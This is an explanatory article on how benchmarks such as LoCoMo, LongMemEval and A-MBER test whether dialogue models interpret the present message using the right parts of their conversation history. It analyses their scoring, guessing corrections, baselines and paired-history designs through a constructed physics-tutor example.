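# Testing whether conversational models use remembered history correctly: judgment, evidence retrieval and explanation

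## What it means for a dialogue model to use history correctly

A dialogue model is a language model that converses with a person, and many now keep some record of earlier conversations. This history consists of all earlier turns between the user and the model, usually spread over many sessions. Researchers test how well a model remembers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of conversations and questions with known answers. Most of these questions are about facts, such as where the user went on holiday or which restaurant the assistant recommended. A newer group of tests, which are harder to score, measures whether a model uses the history to interpret the present message correctly, and whether it relies on the right part of the history to do so.

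### One line and its history

In a constructed example, a school student named Mira studies physics with a dialogue model as her tutor. In their seventh session, the tutor offers to go over her lab report, and she writes, "It's fine, I'll do it myself." This message is the anchor turn, the present message that the model has to interpret. On its own, it is neutral or even a good sign. The table lists five earlier turns, numbered by session and position within it.

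| Turn | What happens | Bearing on the anchor turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Mira points out that the tutor promised a practice sheet before her test and never produced it | A broken promise of help |
| 3.6 | Mira, pleased at having solved a problem, says of the next one: "I'll do it myself!" | None, despite the same words |
| 4.7 | Mira asks the tutor to stop pitying her | A complaint about the manner of the help |
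| 5.4 | The tutor has apologized for the missing sheet and added how hard things must be for her; Mira replies that it is pitying her again and asks to get on with the questions | A failed repair |
| 6.2 | Mira mentions a poor mark on a chemistry quiz | None |

The line reads as withdrawal when considered alongside turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4. Mira has stopped expecting anything useful from the tutor's offers, and declining politely is the easiest way to avoid them.

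The tutor's role here could involve four tasks, and a model can manage some of them without the others. The first is to recall a stated fact, such as what the tutor promised before the test. The history contains the answer, a practice sheet, almost word for word, and the question includes the thing to look for. The second is judgment, where the model must say what the anchor turn means or what state Mira is in. The answer is withdrawal, and no earlier turn contains it. The third is retrieval, where the model must find the earlier turns that support that interpretation, and the fourth is explanation, where it must explain how those turns connect to the anchor turn.

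How well a model recalls history is a weak guide to how well it uses it. A tutor that can recite the broken promise on request may still answer the anchor turn with "Great, good luck!", because nothing in Mira's message prompted it to recall the promise. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) gives a plainer example. A user mentions a broken ankle and six weeks in a cast, and weeks later asks how to relax at the weekend. A good reply suggests something sedentary, although the question does not mention the ankle.

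A model can also reach the right judgment for bad reasons. Suppose the task offers four labels for Mira's state: confident, withdrawn, amused, relieved. A model that has seen none of the earlier sessions might pick "withdrawn" because people who write "it's fine" often don't mean it. In *A-MBER* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of emotional interpretation, a model without the earlier sessions still scored 0.34 on judgment. Another model might have the whole history, focus on the chemistry mark in turn 6.2, decide that Mira is discouraged about her grades, and also pick "withdrawn". Both models get full credit, but the second would probably console her about the mark in its next message, which is more or less what she complained about in turn 4.7. The reason therefore matters in practice as well as for scoring. *A-MBER* states the aim as reaching a judgment "for the right historical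 reasons".

A benchmark can check a model's reasons only if annotators have marked the gold evidence, meaning the earlier turns that they think support the correct answer. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) defines this formally. The history is an ordered list of turns, H = (t₁, …, tₙ), and each question q has a reference answer and a set of supporting turns G_q ⊆ H. Each member of G_q is a whole message with its own identifier. For the judgment about Mira, G_q = {2.4, 4.7, 5.4}. G_q doesn't show which turns a given model relied on, so that has to be tested separately.

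### How a model gets at its history

A language model has no access to earlier sessions unless software supplies information from them. The software can do this in roughly three ways, and Mira's tutor could fail differently under each.

The simplest method is to put the whole history into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. This leaves nothing out, but the reader (the language model that writes the answer from the history it is given) then has to find three short turns among hundreds, and the computation needed for each reply grows with the length of the history. For short histories, this method still seems hard to beat. Pakhomov and colleagues compared it with Mem0, a system that stores extracted memories, on histories of under 150 conversations. Even on their hardest questions, where the evidence was spread over several messages, full context reached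 70–82% accuracy, while Mem0 reached 30–45%.

A second approach stores the turns, searches them and passes only the best matches to the reader. Lexical search, for which BM25 is the standard method, ranks stored passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors close together. It then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Embedding search usually does somewhat better. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched whole sessions and kept the top five. Recall of the relevant sessions was 0.63 with BM25 and 0.72 with each of two embedding models.

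Neither lexical nor embedding search suits the anchor turn very well. A lexical search for "It's fine, I'll do it myself" would rank turn 3.6 at or near the top because it contains the same phrase, but that turn points to the wrong reading. Turn 2.4 is about a practice sheet and shares almost no words with the query. An embedding search could do better, but it might not. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) points out that high similarity shows that a passage is about a topic, not that it contains the needed fact. The tutor could write a better query, such as "times when Mira felt let down", but only if it already suspected what the line means.

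In the remaining approach, a language model reads each session and records what seems worth keeping as short facts or summaries, which later replies draw on. These notes are compact and easy to search, but the model writes them without knowing what the later questions will be. It might keep "Mira likes to solve problems on her own" from session 3 and "Mira had a physics test" from session 2. These notes omit the broken promise and support the wrong interpretation.

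Petrov and colleagues, who work for the memory company xmemory, express this loss with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the original history, Z the notes made from it, and A the answer to some later question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Rewriting can make an answer easier to find, but it cannot add information about the answer that the history lacked. Their own remedy is to fix in advance which fields the notes must contain and to reject any record that leaves a required field empty. This works when one can list the fields beforehand (dates, prices, which database a team chose). It is less clear what field would have caught Mira's tone in turn 5.4.

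Systems often mix these approaches, and experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest why. Replacing the original text with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall, though it helped on questions that require information from several sessions. Keeping the original text and adding the extracted facts only to the search index raised recall by 9.4% and answer accuracy by 5.4% on average.

### LoCoMo

Almost every memory system in this literature reports a score on at least one of two recall benchmarks. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older one, LoCoMo. Its conversations are between two language-model agents, each given a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events. The agents chatted over many sessions, sharing images as well as text, and human annotators then edited the conversations to make them consistent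 throughout and with the timelines. The published version has ten conversations, which average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) over up to 32 sessions. Older papers give other figures because an earlier release had more and shorter conversations.

*The Sleeping Agent* (2026) counts 1,986 questions on these ten conversations. They fall into five types:

- Single-hop questions (841) need one place in the conversation.
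- Multi-hop questions (282) need several places combined.
- Temporal questions (321) turn on dates and order.
- Open-domain questions (96) need commonsense or world knowledge on top of the conversation.
- Adversarial questions (the remaining 446) try to draw an answer where the conversation supports none.

The first four counts come from *AMA* (2026) and add up to 1,540. Most recent papers use this total because they leave out the adversarial questions. *The Sleeping Agent* gives a good reason to exclude them. The scoring rule awards a point whenever the model replies that no information is available, so a system that has lost the content scores well on them.

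Each question is labelled with the identifiers of the turns that contain the evidence for its answer. One question is about when a speaker named Caroline went to a support group. The reference answer is 7 May 2023, and the evidence label is D1:3, which means the third turn of the first session. That session took place on 8 May, so the model has to find the turn and then use the session date to work out the answer.

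### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues objected that LoCoMo consists of chats between two people, whereas users mostly come to an assistant with tasks. It also has no questions about what the assistant said, or about facts that later changed. Their own benchmark, LongMemEval, has 500 questions that test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning over several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and abstention (declining to give a definite answer because the history does not support one).

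LongMemEval started from a list of 164 user attributes, such as occupation, pets or commuting. For each attribute, a language model wrote an imaginary user's background and proposed questions about it. Experts kept about 5% of the questions and rewrote them. They then broke each answer into evidence statements, and two language models acted out a conversation in which the user mentions the statement in passing while asking for something else. For instance, a user mentions buying a new car while asking about car insurance. The experts edited roughly 70% of these sessions by hand and marked where each evidence statement appears, and these marked locations serve as the gold evidence.

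Finally, Wu and colleagues mixed the evidence sessions with unrelated ones, half simulated in the same way and half taken from public chat collections. The shorter standard version, LongMemEval-S, gives the model about 115,000 tokens of history per question. The longer one, LongMemEval-M, has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

The five abilities correspond to seven question types because information extraction covers three of the types. The examples below are from Wu and colleagues, and the counts are from the breakdown in *MutMem* (2026).

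| Question type | Questions | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 64 | How long is my commute? | 45 minutes each way |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? | Roscioli |
| Single session, preference | 30 | What would go with my photography setup? | Accessories that fit the user's Sony camera |
| Multi-session | 121 | How many musical instruments do I own? | Four, each mentioned separately |
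| Knowledge update | 72 | Where was my most recent family trip? | Paris, which came after Hawaii |
| Temporal reasoning | 127 | How many months since I last visited a museum with a friend? | Five |
| Abstention | 30 | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned such a tank |

### What a correct answer establishes

Answers on both benchmarks can take many forms, so researchers now usually have a second language model, the model judge, grade them. In *EnSIMem* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, but not what the system retrieved. Its instructions for LoCoMo also tell the judge to be generous and to accept a longer answer if it "touches the same topic as the gold answer". Some of the reference answers are also wrong. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), by the memory software company Penfield Labs, counts 99 errors in 1,540 reference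 answers.

Even so, a correct answer to a recall question is decent evidence that the fact reached the model, since hardly anyone would guess "Roscioli" from the question alone. The right label for Mira's mood is much easier to guess because there are only four options, so a judgment score needs more checking than a recall score. A correct answer still does not show which turns the model relied on. Checking that requires a system that reveals what it retrieved, as well as gold evidence, which both benchmarks supply, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) notes.

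A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the failure may be in memory or in reasoning. Petrov and colleagues complain that many of the questions require both, so a model may have the right turns available and still get the arithmetic wrong.

The larger limit is that nearly all the questions mention what the model should look for, such as a commute, a restaurant or a trip, whereas Mira's message doesn't. A model could answer every factual question about her seven sessions correctly and still wish her good luck with the lab report. LongMemEval's preference questions come closest to testing the use of history, since the photographer asks for accessories without mentioning the brand of camera. But there are only 30 of them, and they concern tastes and belongings.

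Published scores on either benchmark also go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tried 97 of their questions on ChatGPT's memory feature, with histories of only three to six sessions. The version running on GPT-4o got 58% right, compared with 92% when the same model read the full text. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) tested six memory systems with the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, writing the answers. They scored between 46% and 88% on LongMemEval-S and between 66% and 90% on LoCoMo, depending on the system and the judge. Penfield Labs adds that a whole LongMemEval-S history fits into a modern context window, so a system can take the test without separate memory.

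*MutMem* reports 91.8% on LongMemEval, with a search that found all the gold evidence for every question. The system correctly answered all 56 questions about the assistant's own earlier statements, but only 22 of the 30 preference questions. The gap is uncertain with so few questions (Pakhomov and colleagues put the margin of error for preference questions at about ±18 percentage points), but we would expect a gap in this direction if using a remembered fact is harder than repeating it.

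## A-MBER: one benchmark that tests judgment, retrieval and explanation together

A-MBER, the Affective Memory Benchmark for Emotion Recognition, combines judgment, retrieval and explanation tasks ("affective" means related to emotion). Wen and colleagues published it in April 2026 under the name of a Shanghai company that develops Memory Bear, a memory system for language models. They used it to compare five ways of giving a model access to the conversation history.

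### What an item contains

Each item has five parts: the history up to a chosen point, the anchor turn at that point, a question, the expected answer, and the gold evidence as a list of turn identifiers. In every conversation, a student meets with a teacher or counselor over many sessions, and the questions are mainly about the student's state. Mira and her tutor fit this pattern, and her "It's fine, I'll do it myself" could be the anchor turn for all three kinds of item.

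The dialogue also comes with short written descriptions of how the speaker sounded. For Mira's anchor turn, the description might be "flat voice, quick reply". The benchmark uses no recordings, so it can test any text model. Wen and colleagues can remove a description or make it vaguer to see whether the history makes up for the lost information.

### How the conversations and questions are made

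A single language-model agent generates the material in stages. With Mira as the example, the stages would go as follows:

1. The agent starts from a pool of personas, which might include a proud, hard-working student and a well-meaning but forgetful tutor.
2. It plans the whole relationship before anyone speaks. The plan has an outline, a script for each session, a list of events (the tutor promises a practice sheet and forgets it), an emotion arc (trust, annoyance, withdrawal) and a plan of the questions to come.
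3. It writes the dialogue.
4. It annotates the finished dialogue with emotions, the state of the relationship and the supporting evidence, using turn identifiers.
5. It writes the questions, beginning with the hard ones that form the core of the benchmark.
6. A final round of pruning removes duplicates, items that fail a difficulty filter and items with structural faults.

Planning the events first ensures that late moments depend on early ones, which might not happen in a free conversation. Wen and colleagues also considered letting several agents talk to each other. They rate that method higher for spontaneity and for keeping the characters distinct, but lower for consistency over many sessions. They give these ratings in words ("high" or "moderate"), without measurements.

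Planning sets the intended emotion before the dialogue is written, so the dialogue may fail to convey it. Suppose the arc has Mira withdrawn by session 7, but the dialogue only makes her sound tired. A careful reader would choose "tired" and be marked wrong. Tying the annotations to visible turns reduces this risk somewhat. Wen and colleagues leave human-revised dialogue to future versions, whereas Wu and colleagues had experts edit most of LongMemEval's evidence sessions by hand.

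The difficulty filter removed items that were too easy, but Wen and colleagues do not say what counted as too easy. If it removed items that a model could answer without the history, it directly lowered the no-history baseline. They attribute the low baseline to their decision to concentrate on messages that make little sense alone, so it is weak evidence of how often real messages need history.

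### Scoring the three tasks

Judgment items usually offer a set of labels, and the model gets a point for choosing the right one. For retrieval, the score compares the turns that the model names with the gold evidence. One version, set match, gives credit only if the two sets are identical. The other, turn-level F1, gives partial credit by combining precision P (the share of named turns that are in the gold evidence) and recall R (the share of the gold evidence that the model named):

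F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Mira's gold evidence is turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4. If a model names 4.7, 5.4 and the chemistry mark in 6.2, its precision and recall are both 2/3, so its F1 is 0.67, but its set match is 0. Wen and colleagues list both measures but do not say which one produced their retrieval results.

A model judge grades each explanation on four things: whether its reading of the anchor turn is right, whether it draws on suitable evidence, whether any key step in the reasoning is missing, and whether it adds claims that nothing in the history supports.

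### Memory levels and harder items

Every item has a memory level from 0 to 3, which indicates how much the answer depends on earlier history. Wen and colleagues describe only levels 0 and 3. At level 0, the current exchange is mostly enough, as it would be if Mira wrote that she was furious about her mark. At level 3, nobody could interpret the anchor turn reliably without combining material from earlier sessions, as would be the case with "It's fine, I'll do it myself."

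Another label records the form of reasoning each item requires. Direct or single-hop items need at most one earlier turn, and multi-hop items need several. Trajectory items depend on how the student's feelings developed across sessions, and conflict items combine several pieces of evidence with an ambiguous anchor turn.

Some items are deliberately harder. Modality-missing items leave out part of the present signal, such as the description of the voice, and modality-ambiguous items make it unclear. Adversarial items are designed to elicit a wrong or overconfident answer. Some include a distractor, such as Mira's cheerful "I'll do it myself!" in turn 3.6. In others, the history doesn't support a firm conclusion, so the correct response is cautious.

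### The ladder of access conditions

Wen and colleagues ran the same items under five ordered conditions. Comparing each condition with the previous one is meant to isolate one source of improvement.

| Condition | What the reader receives | What the step up to it is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No history | The anchor turn, or minimal local context | Starting point: wording and guesswork |
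| Long context | A large stretch of raw history | Access to the past |
| Retrieved memory | The current input and a selection from the history | Selection of relevant turns |
| Structured memory | Material from Red Bear AI Memory, which organizes what it stores | Organization of the memory |
| Gold evidence | The supporting turns from the annotation | What better access to evidence could still add |

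Other researchers use similar ladders. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), for example, includes matched runs in which the model receives no evidence, the full context, retrieved passages or gold evidence.

The score without memory depends on the instructions. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes the full text of its no-memory prompt, which states that the model has no access to the conversation, asks it to try its best from general knowledge, and lets it reply that it doesn't have enough information. A model with this option will sometimes decline to answer questions, some of which it would have got right by luck if it had to pick a label. Wen and colleagues don't give their prompt.

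The higher steps also mix several effects. Going from long context to retrieved memory removes irrelevant turns but may also drop relevant ones, and the score shows only the net result. Going from retrieved to structured memory changes both what the system stores and how it searches.

In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated storage failures from search failures. They tested six memory systems on BEAM-100K, a set of 20 long conversations with 20 questions each. In one run, the reader received the original turns that support the answer. In another, it received the records that a memory system had made from those turns. If accuracy is lower with the records, the system lost information when it wrote them. Four of the six systems fell well short of the original turns. The other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, came close, but with ordinary search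 their accuracy was 21 to 22 points lower, so their main problem was finding the right records. A-MBER has no such comparison, so Red Bear's remaining gap to the gold-evidence condition could come from storage, search or both.

### The main results

| Task | No history | Long context | Retrieved memory | Red Bear AI Memory | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
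| Retrieval | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Explanation | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A system with ordinary retrieval scores 0.58 on judgment, and supplying the gold evidence raises this to 0.81. The difference of 0.23 is the loss from imperfect selection, including both missing evidence and distracting extra text. Better selection cannot recover the remaining 0.19 needed for a perfect score. Red Bear cuts the selection loss by about half, to 0.12.

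These averages don't show how often a model is right for the right reasons, which is what Wen and colleagues set out to measure. To show that, they would need to report how often a model gets both the label and the evidence right for the same anchor turn. Red Bear scores 0.69 on judgment and 0.66 on retrieval. If both figures were shares of fully correct answers on the same anchor turns, the share with both correct could be from 0.35 to 0.66.

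The 0.19 that remains with gold evidence is also hard to interpret. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a gold-evidence run as an upper bound on the supply of memory for a given model, which must still combine the evidence and reason from it. Wen and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to the difficulty of interpreting emotions, but their control questions cast doubt on this. With gold evidence, the score was 0.79 on emotions that the student only implies and that depend on distant history, but no better on facts from distant history (0.78). A question about what the tutor promised Mira should be nearly trivial for a model given turn 2.4. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, scores on plain memory questions were close to perfect once the model had the gold memories. The missing points on A-MBER may therefore come partly from a weak reader model, faulty reference answers or strict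 scoring.

### Results by memory level

| Memory level | No history | Long context | Retrieved memory | Red Bear AI Memory | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At level 3, the score is 0.16 without history and 0.72 with gold evidence. This gap of 0.56 is larger than the 0.32 at level 0, so the levels seem to track how much an item depends on the past. Items that need more history are also harder to find evidence for, with the selection loss rising from 0.14 at level 0 to 0.29 at level 3. They are harder to answer even with gold evidence, where the remaining loss rises from 0.16 to 0.28.

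*MemEye* (2026), a benchmark for agents that remember images as well as text, shows a similar decline. Given the gold clues, the model GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.673 on questions about single items, 0.601 on those that relate several items, and 0.558 on those where later information changes or overrides earlier information.

The 0.16 is lower than the 0.25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. That would make sense if level 3 messages have misleading wording, as Mira's does. But Wen and colleagues do not report how many options the questions have, so readers cannot correct the scores for guessing. They also give a single figure per system in the breakdowns by level and type, without explaining how it combines exact matches, F1 values and judge scores.

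Gold evidence raises the score on Level 0 items from 0.52 to 0.84, even though these items are supposed to be answerable from the current exchange. The rise is even larger, from 0.45 to 0.84, for questions about an emotion the student is expressing at that moment. The most likely explanation is that the no-history baseline lacks part of the current session as well as the earlier ones. In that case, the gap between the bottom two rungs overstates the value of earlier sessions, because some of the gain comes from reading the last few messages.

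### Missing details

The paper has no appendix, and Wen and colleagues give no item counts, model names or error bars. Without the model names, we can't check whether all five conditions used the same reader model. If Red Bear used a stronger one than the retrieved-memory baseline did, part of its lead is due to that model rather than to its memory.

The missing item counts matter most for the smaller categories. For a score p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

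±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 0.69 has a margin of error of ±0.09 with 100 items and ±0.03 with 1,000. Red Bear's lead of 0.11 over retrieved memory on judgment would be hard to attribute to chance with a few hundred items, but a subset of 30 items has a margin of about ±0.18. The five conditions rank in the same order, with no ties, in all 23 columns of scores the paper reports. Such consistent results would be surprising from small subsets, though not from very large ones.

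Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the comparison, because the released evaluation software supports only two conditions, the current session up to the anchor turn and the complete history. It does not cover the retrieved-memory, structured-memory and gold-evidence runs, which produced the benchmark's most interesting results.

### Scores that are hard to explain

The no-history baseline scores 0.29 on retrieval, although most of the turns it has to name aren't in its input. Retrieval questions might be multiple choice, in which case guessing among four candidate turns would score about 0.25. This seems plausible because the same baseline scores 0.27 on facts from distant history, which would be hard to guess in free text. Alternatively, the gold evidence might include the anchor turn. If Mira's item counted the anchor turn and three earlier turns, a model that named only the anchor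 turn would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/4, giving an F1 of 0.4.

In the top condition, the model receives the gold evidence and could get a perfect retrieval score by copying out the identifiers, but it scores only 0.79. The model may have received the turns mixed in with surrounding text, or it may have left out turns that seemed less important. For example, naming only two of Mira's three turns gives an F1 of 0.8. Neither explanation involves search, so the retrieval scores must measure more than search. Red Bear's 0.66 therefore does not mean that it found 66% of the evidence.

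The adversarial scores also don't match across breakdowns. One breakdown gives a gold-evidence score of 0.66 on adversarial items. Another splits those items into three groups, with scores of 0.68, 0.75 and 0.77. If every item belongs to exactly one group, the overall score is a weighted average of the three and cannot be below 0.68. Red Bear's scores have the same problem, with 0.54 overall and 0.56 in its lowest group. The discrepancies are small and could come from overlapping groups, a different selection of items or a mistake. Wen and colleagues do not comment on them.

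Adversarial scores are lowest on items with insufficient evidence, where the no-history baseline gets 0.19. This is surprisingly low, because a model that has seen no history should answer that it can't tell. On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, removing the history does raise scores for this reason. A-MBER's prompt may have pushed the model towards a definite label, or credit may have required saying what was missing. It is also unclear what the gold-evidence condition supplies for items designed to lack sufficient evidence.

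### The company's own product comes first

Red Bear AI Memory, the best system apart from the gold-evidence condition, is the company's own product. A month before A-MBER, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) described the memory engine in *Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* and said it is especially useful in long interactions and when signals conflict or are missing. They illustrated the need for it with an example that could almost be an A-MBER item, a short remark that sounds neutral but conveys resignation after repeated frustration. The benchmark then tested much the same situations, and the product did best in them.

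The result could still be right despite this overlap, and the engine's design plausibly explains why it would do well. The engine stores emotions as separate records with their context, source and time. Such a record could preserve Mira's irritation in turn 5.4, which a memory made only of facts would probably drop. Red Bear's lead over retrieved memory is also largest where these records should help most. It is 0.16 on trajectory items and on implied emotions, compared with 0.08 on single-hop items and recent facts.

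Between standard and adversarial items, Red Bear and retrieved memory both fall by 0.19, and the no-history baseline falls by 0.17. Wen and colleagues write that structured memory "declines less sharply" than the weaker baselines when the present signal is degraded or misleading, but this is true only in proportion to each system's standard score. Red Bear keeps 74% of its standard score, compared with 69% for retrieved memory and 56% for the baseline.

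Independent evidence on structured memory is less favorable, although it comes from recall benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that none of their six memory systems beat the best search over the raw history. On LongMemEval-S, the best memory system, LightMem, got 64.0% right, compared with 78.0% for raw search. Raw search fell to 63.2% with a weaker embedding model, so the ranking depended on the search method. Wen and colleagues don't describe the search method in their retrieved-memory baseline, so Red Bear's lead might shrink or disappear against a stronger one. The clearest exception in Zhou and colleagues' results was abstention, where a memory system came first on both benchmarks. This agrees with Red Bear's lead over retrieved memory on insufficient-evidence items (0.56 to 0.43), though Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks had only 30 and 40 such questions.

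The company's own earlier figures also show a much smaller advantage. In *Memory Bear AI A Breakthrough from Memory to Cognition* (2025), Memory Bear scored 74.39 ± 0.41% on LoCoMo, compared with 72.90 ± 0.19% for the full history and 50.15 ± 0.16% for the best plain retrieval. Its lead over the full history was 1.5 points, while Red Bear's lead over long context on A-MBER judgment is 22 points. Plain retrieval scored far below the full history on LoCoMo but scores above it on A-MBER.

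Results elsewhere suggest that the order of these two rungs depends on the length of the history and on the model reading it. Pakhomov and colleagues found that full context worked better for the first 30 conversations, and they considered it workable up to about 150. In *BioMem* (2026), the full history beat four memory systems on 325 medical questions. In *EngramaBench* (2026), GPT-4o with the full history had the highest combined score, 0.62, while the developers' own memory system, Engrama, led only on questions that connect separate areas of a person's life. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a mid-sized model with the full history got only 22.2% on LongMemEval-S. A-MBER's order is therefore possible, but it is hard to say where else it would apply without knowing which model was used or how long the histories were.

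### Limits that the authors state

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that generated conversations are tidier than real ones. Real students change the subject, contradict themselves and reply at odd times, and the chain of events behind a mood is rarely so neat. They also caution against generalizing from a single kind of relationship, since companions, friends and customer-service agents don't have the stable roles of a teacher and a student. They warn against reading much into small differences in explanation scores, which depend on the judge and its instructions. For future work, they propose comparing several judges and checking the grades against human ones. They add that the tests with missing or unclear signals cover only part of the ambiguity in real interaction.

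Their remaining concern is that A-MBER marks an anchor turn, the message that needs interpreting, and sets the boundaries of the relevant evidence. Nobody does this in a real conversation. An A-MBER item points the model to Mira's "It's fine, I'll do it myself," but her tutor would have to notice unprompted that the message deserves a closer look.

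## Judgment: ruling out lucky guesses and surface matching

A-MBER's no-history baseline scored 0.34 on judgment, so a correct label is weak evidence that a model used the history. A model choosing among confident, withdrawn, amused and relieved could pick "withdrawn" for Mira by guessing, by using clues in the wording of her message, or by assuming she feels the way students usually do when they turn down help. It could also search the history for similar words and find a turn that happens to suggest the right label. A test needs a separate check for each of these shortcuts.

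### Guessing among the options

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

A model that gets 62% of four-option items right has a chance-corrected score of k = (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.49, which is about what it would get by answering half the items correctly and guessing at random on the rest. With only two options, the same 62% would give k = 0.24. The correction doesn't change the ranking of systems on one test with a fixed number of options, but it matters when comparing results between tests.

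The formula assumes that a model either identifies the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can only rule out "amused" and "relieved" will get half of such items right by guessing, and the formula then gives k = 1/3, although the model could not identify the answer to any of them.

The formula also assumes that no label is a better guess than another, which is often far from true. In a task used in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns news articles to 15 categories. Random guessing would get 6.7% right, but always naming the most common category gets 47.6%. Similarly, if most students in a benchmark are withdrawn, a model that always answers "withdrawn" will score well.

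### The no-history baseline

Accuracy on the same questions without the earlier sessions is a better baseline than 1/m. It counts correct answers that come from lucky guesses, common labels, or clues in the anchor turn or the options. Replacing 1/m with this baseline, b, gives a corrected score of (accuracy − b)/(1 − b), which is the share of the possible improvement over b that the model achieves when given the history. If b is 0.40, an accuracy of 0.62 gives a corrected score of 0.37.

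The baseline can also fall below 1/m, as it may have done on A-MBER's hardest items, where it was 0.16. This happens when the anchor turn's wording is misleading, or when a model declines to answer and gets no credit. On four-option questions, random guessing would score 0.25, which exceeds a baseline of 0.16 without using any history. The higher of b and 1/m is therefore the safer floor.

A model's accuracy without a history also matters, but hiding the history from a model that expects one makes the history look more useful than it is. Romanova and colleagues trained a small add-on that supplied a language model with six of a user's earlier articles. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own articles and 74.5% when they hid those articles at test time, a difference of 4.8 points before rounding. But a separate model trained without any history reached 77.1%, which cuts the gain to 2.3 points.

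Some of the gain over a no-history baseline may also be unrelated to the history's content. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports that inserting a random memory corrected wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at similar rates, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model used the memory. One check is to damage the history while keeping its length and structure. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), a model had to locate an object in an image, and its accuracy rose from 39% to 73% when an earlier dialogue made clear which object the instruction meant. Some damaged dialogues lowered performance nearly to the level of the instruction alone when the instruction was ambiguous, but the damage made almost no difference when it was unambiguous.

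Questions that don't need the history also reduce its measured effect. In *RealCompanion* (2026), dropping questions whose subject was already on screen increased almost every effect.

A model writing a free-text reply has no options to guess among, but it can still write a suitably sympathetic reply using only the anchor turn. The scoring rule in *We Are What We Remember* (2026) therefore gives credit only for details or actions that nobody could infer from the present message, not for repeating the message or offering general empathy. If the tutor told Mira "That sounds frustrating, I'm here for you," it would fail. It could pass by attaching the missing practice sheet without comment, because the rule doesn't require it to mention the past.

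### What people in general feel

A model that has read about the forgotten practice sheet may conclude that Mira is annoyed, since most people would be, without having followed how she reacted. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) tests for this with 1,000 sentences, each describing an event that pleases one person and upsets another, without naming either feeling. A model that attaches one typical emotion to each event must get one of the two people wrong. Existing emotion classifiers did no better than chance, and the best of seven leading language models fell well below human agreement. But the sentences include no history, so they can't test whether a model has learned how a particular person differs from others.

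The usual way to check whether a model uses a user's history is to swap in another user's and measure how far accuracy falls. Romanova and colleagues show that this test is easy to misread. Their model's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when it was given a random user's articles. This was 7.9 points below the model trained without history, so most of the drop came from the harm done by an off-topic history. Supplying only the category labels of the six articles reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one. The gap shrank to 0.9 points when the random history was replaced with a synthetic one, assembled from other users' articles to match the original in category and content. For users who were not in the training data, their own history had an advantage of 0.65 points over a similar user's, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

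Swapping Mira's history for that of a student learning Spanish would therefore show very little. Another physics student with a forgetful tutor would be a better substitute, but the correct label for the substitute must be known to differ from Mira's. If the other student has also given up on the tutor, "withdrawn" is still the right answer, and an unchanged label doesn't show whether the model read the history.

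### Paired histories

Paired histories meet this requirement. The benchmark's makers keep the anchor turn fixed and change one earlier event so that the correct reading flips.

| Turn | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Mira complains about the missing practice sheet | The same |
| 4.7 | Mira asks the tutor to stop pitying her | The same |
| 5.4 | The tutor has apologized and pitied her again; Mira objects | The tutor has sent the sheet without any pity; Mira says it helped and that she now wants to try things alone before asking |
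| Anchor turn | "It's fine, I'll do it myself" | The same |
| Correct label | Withdrawn | Confident |

The model gets credit only if it labels both versions correctly. With four options, independent random guesses succeed on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of pairs, or about 6%. A model that always outputs "withdrawn" labels half the single items correctly but gets no credit for any pair.

A smarter guesser might see that only "withdrawn" and "confident" are plausible. If it ignores the history and picks them with probabilities p and q, it passes a pair with probability pq, which cannot exceed 1/4 because p + q cannot exceed 1. An average pair score reliably above 25% therefore can't come from the anchor turn and options alone, provided they are identical in both versions.

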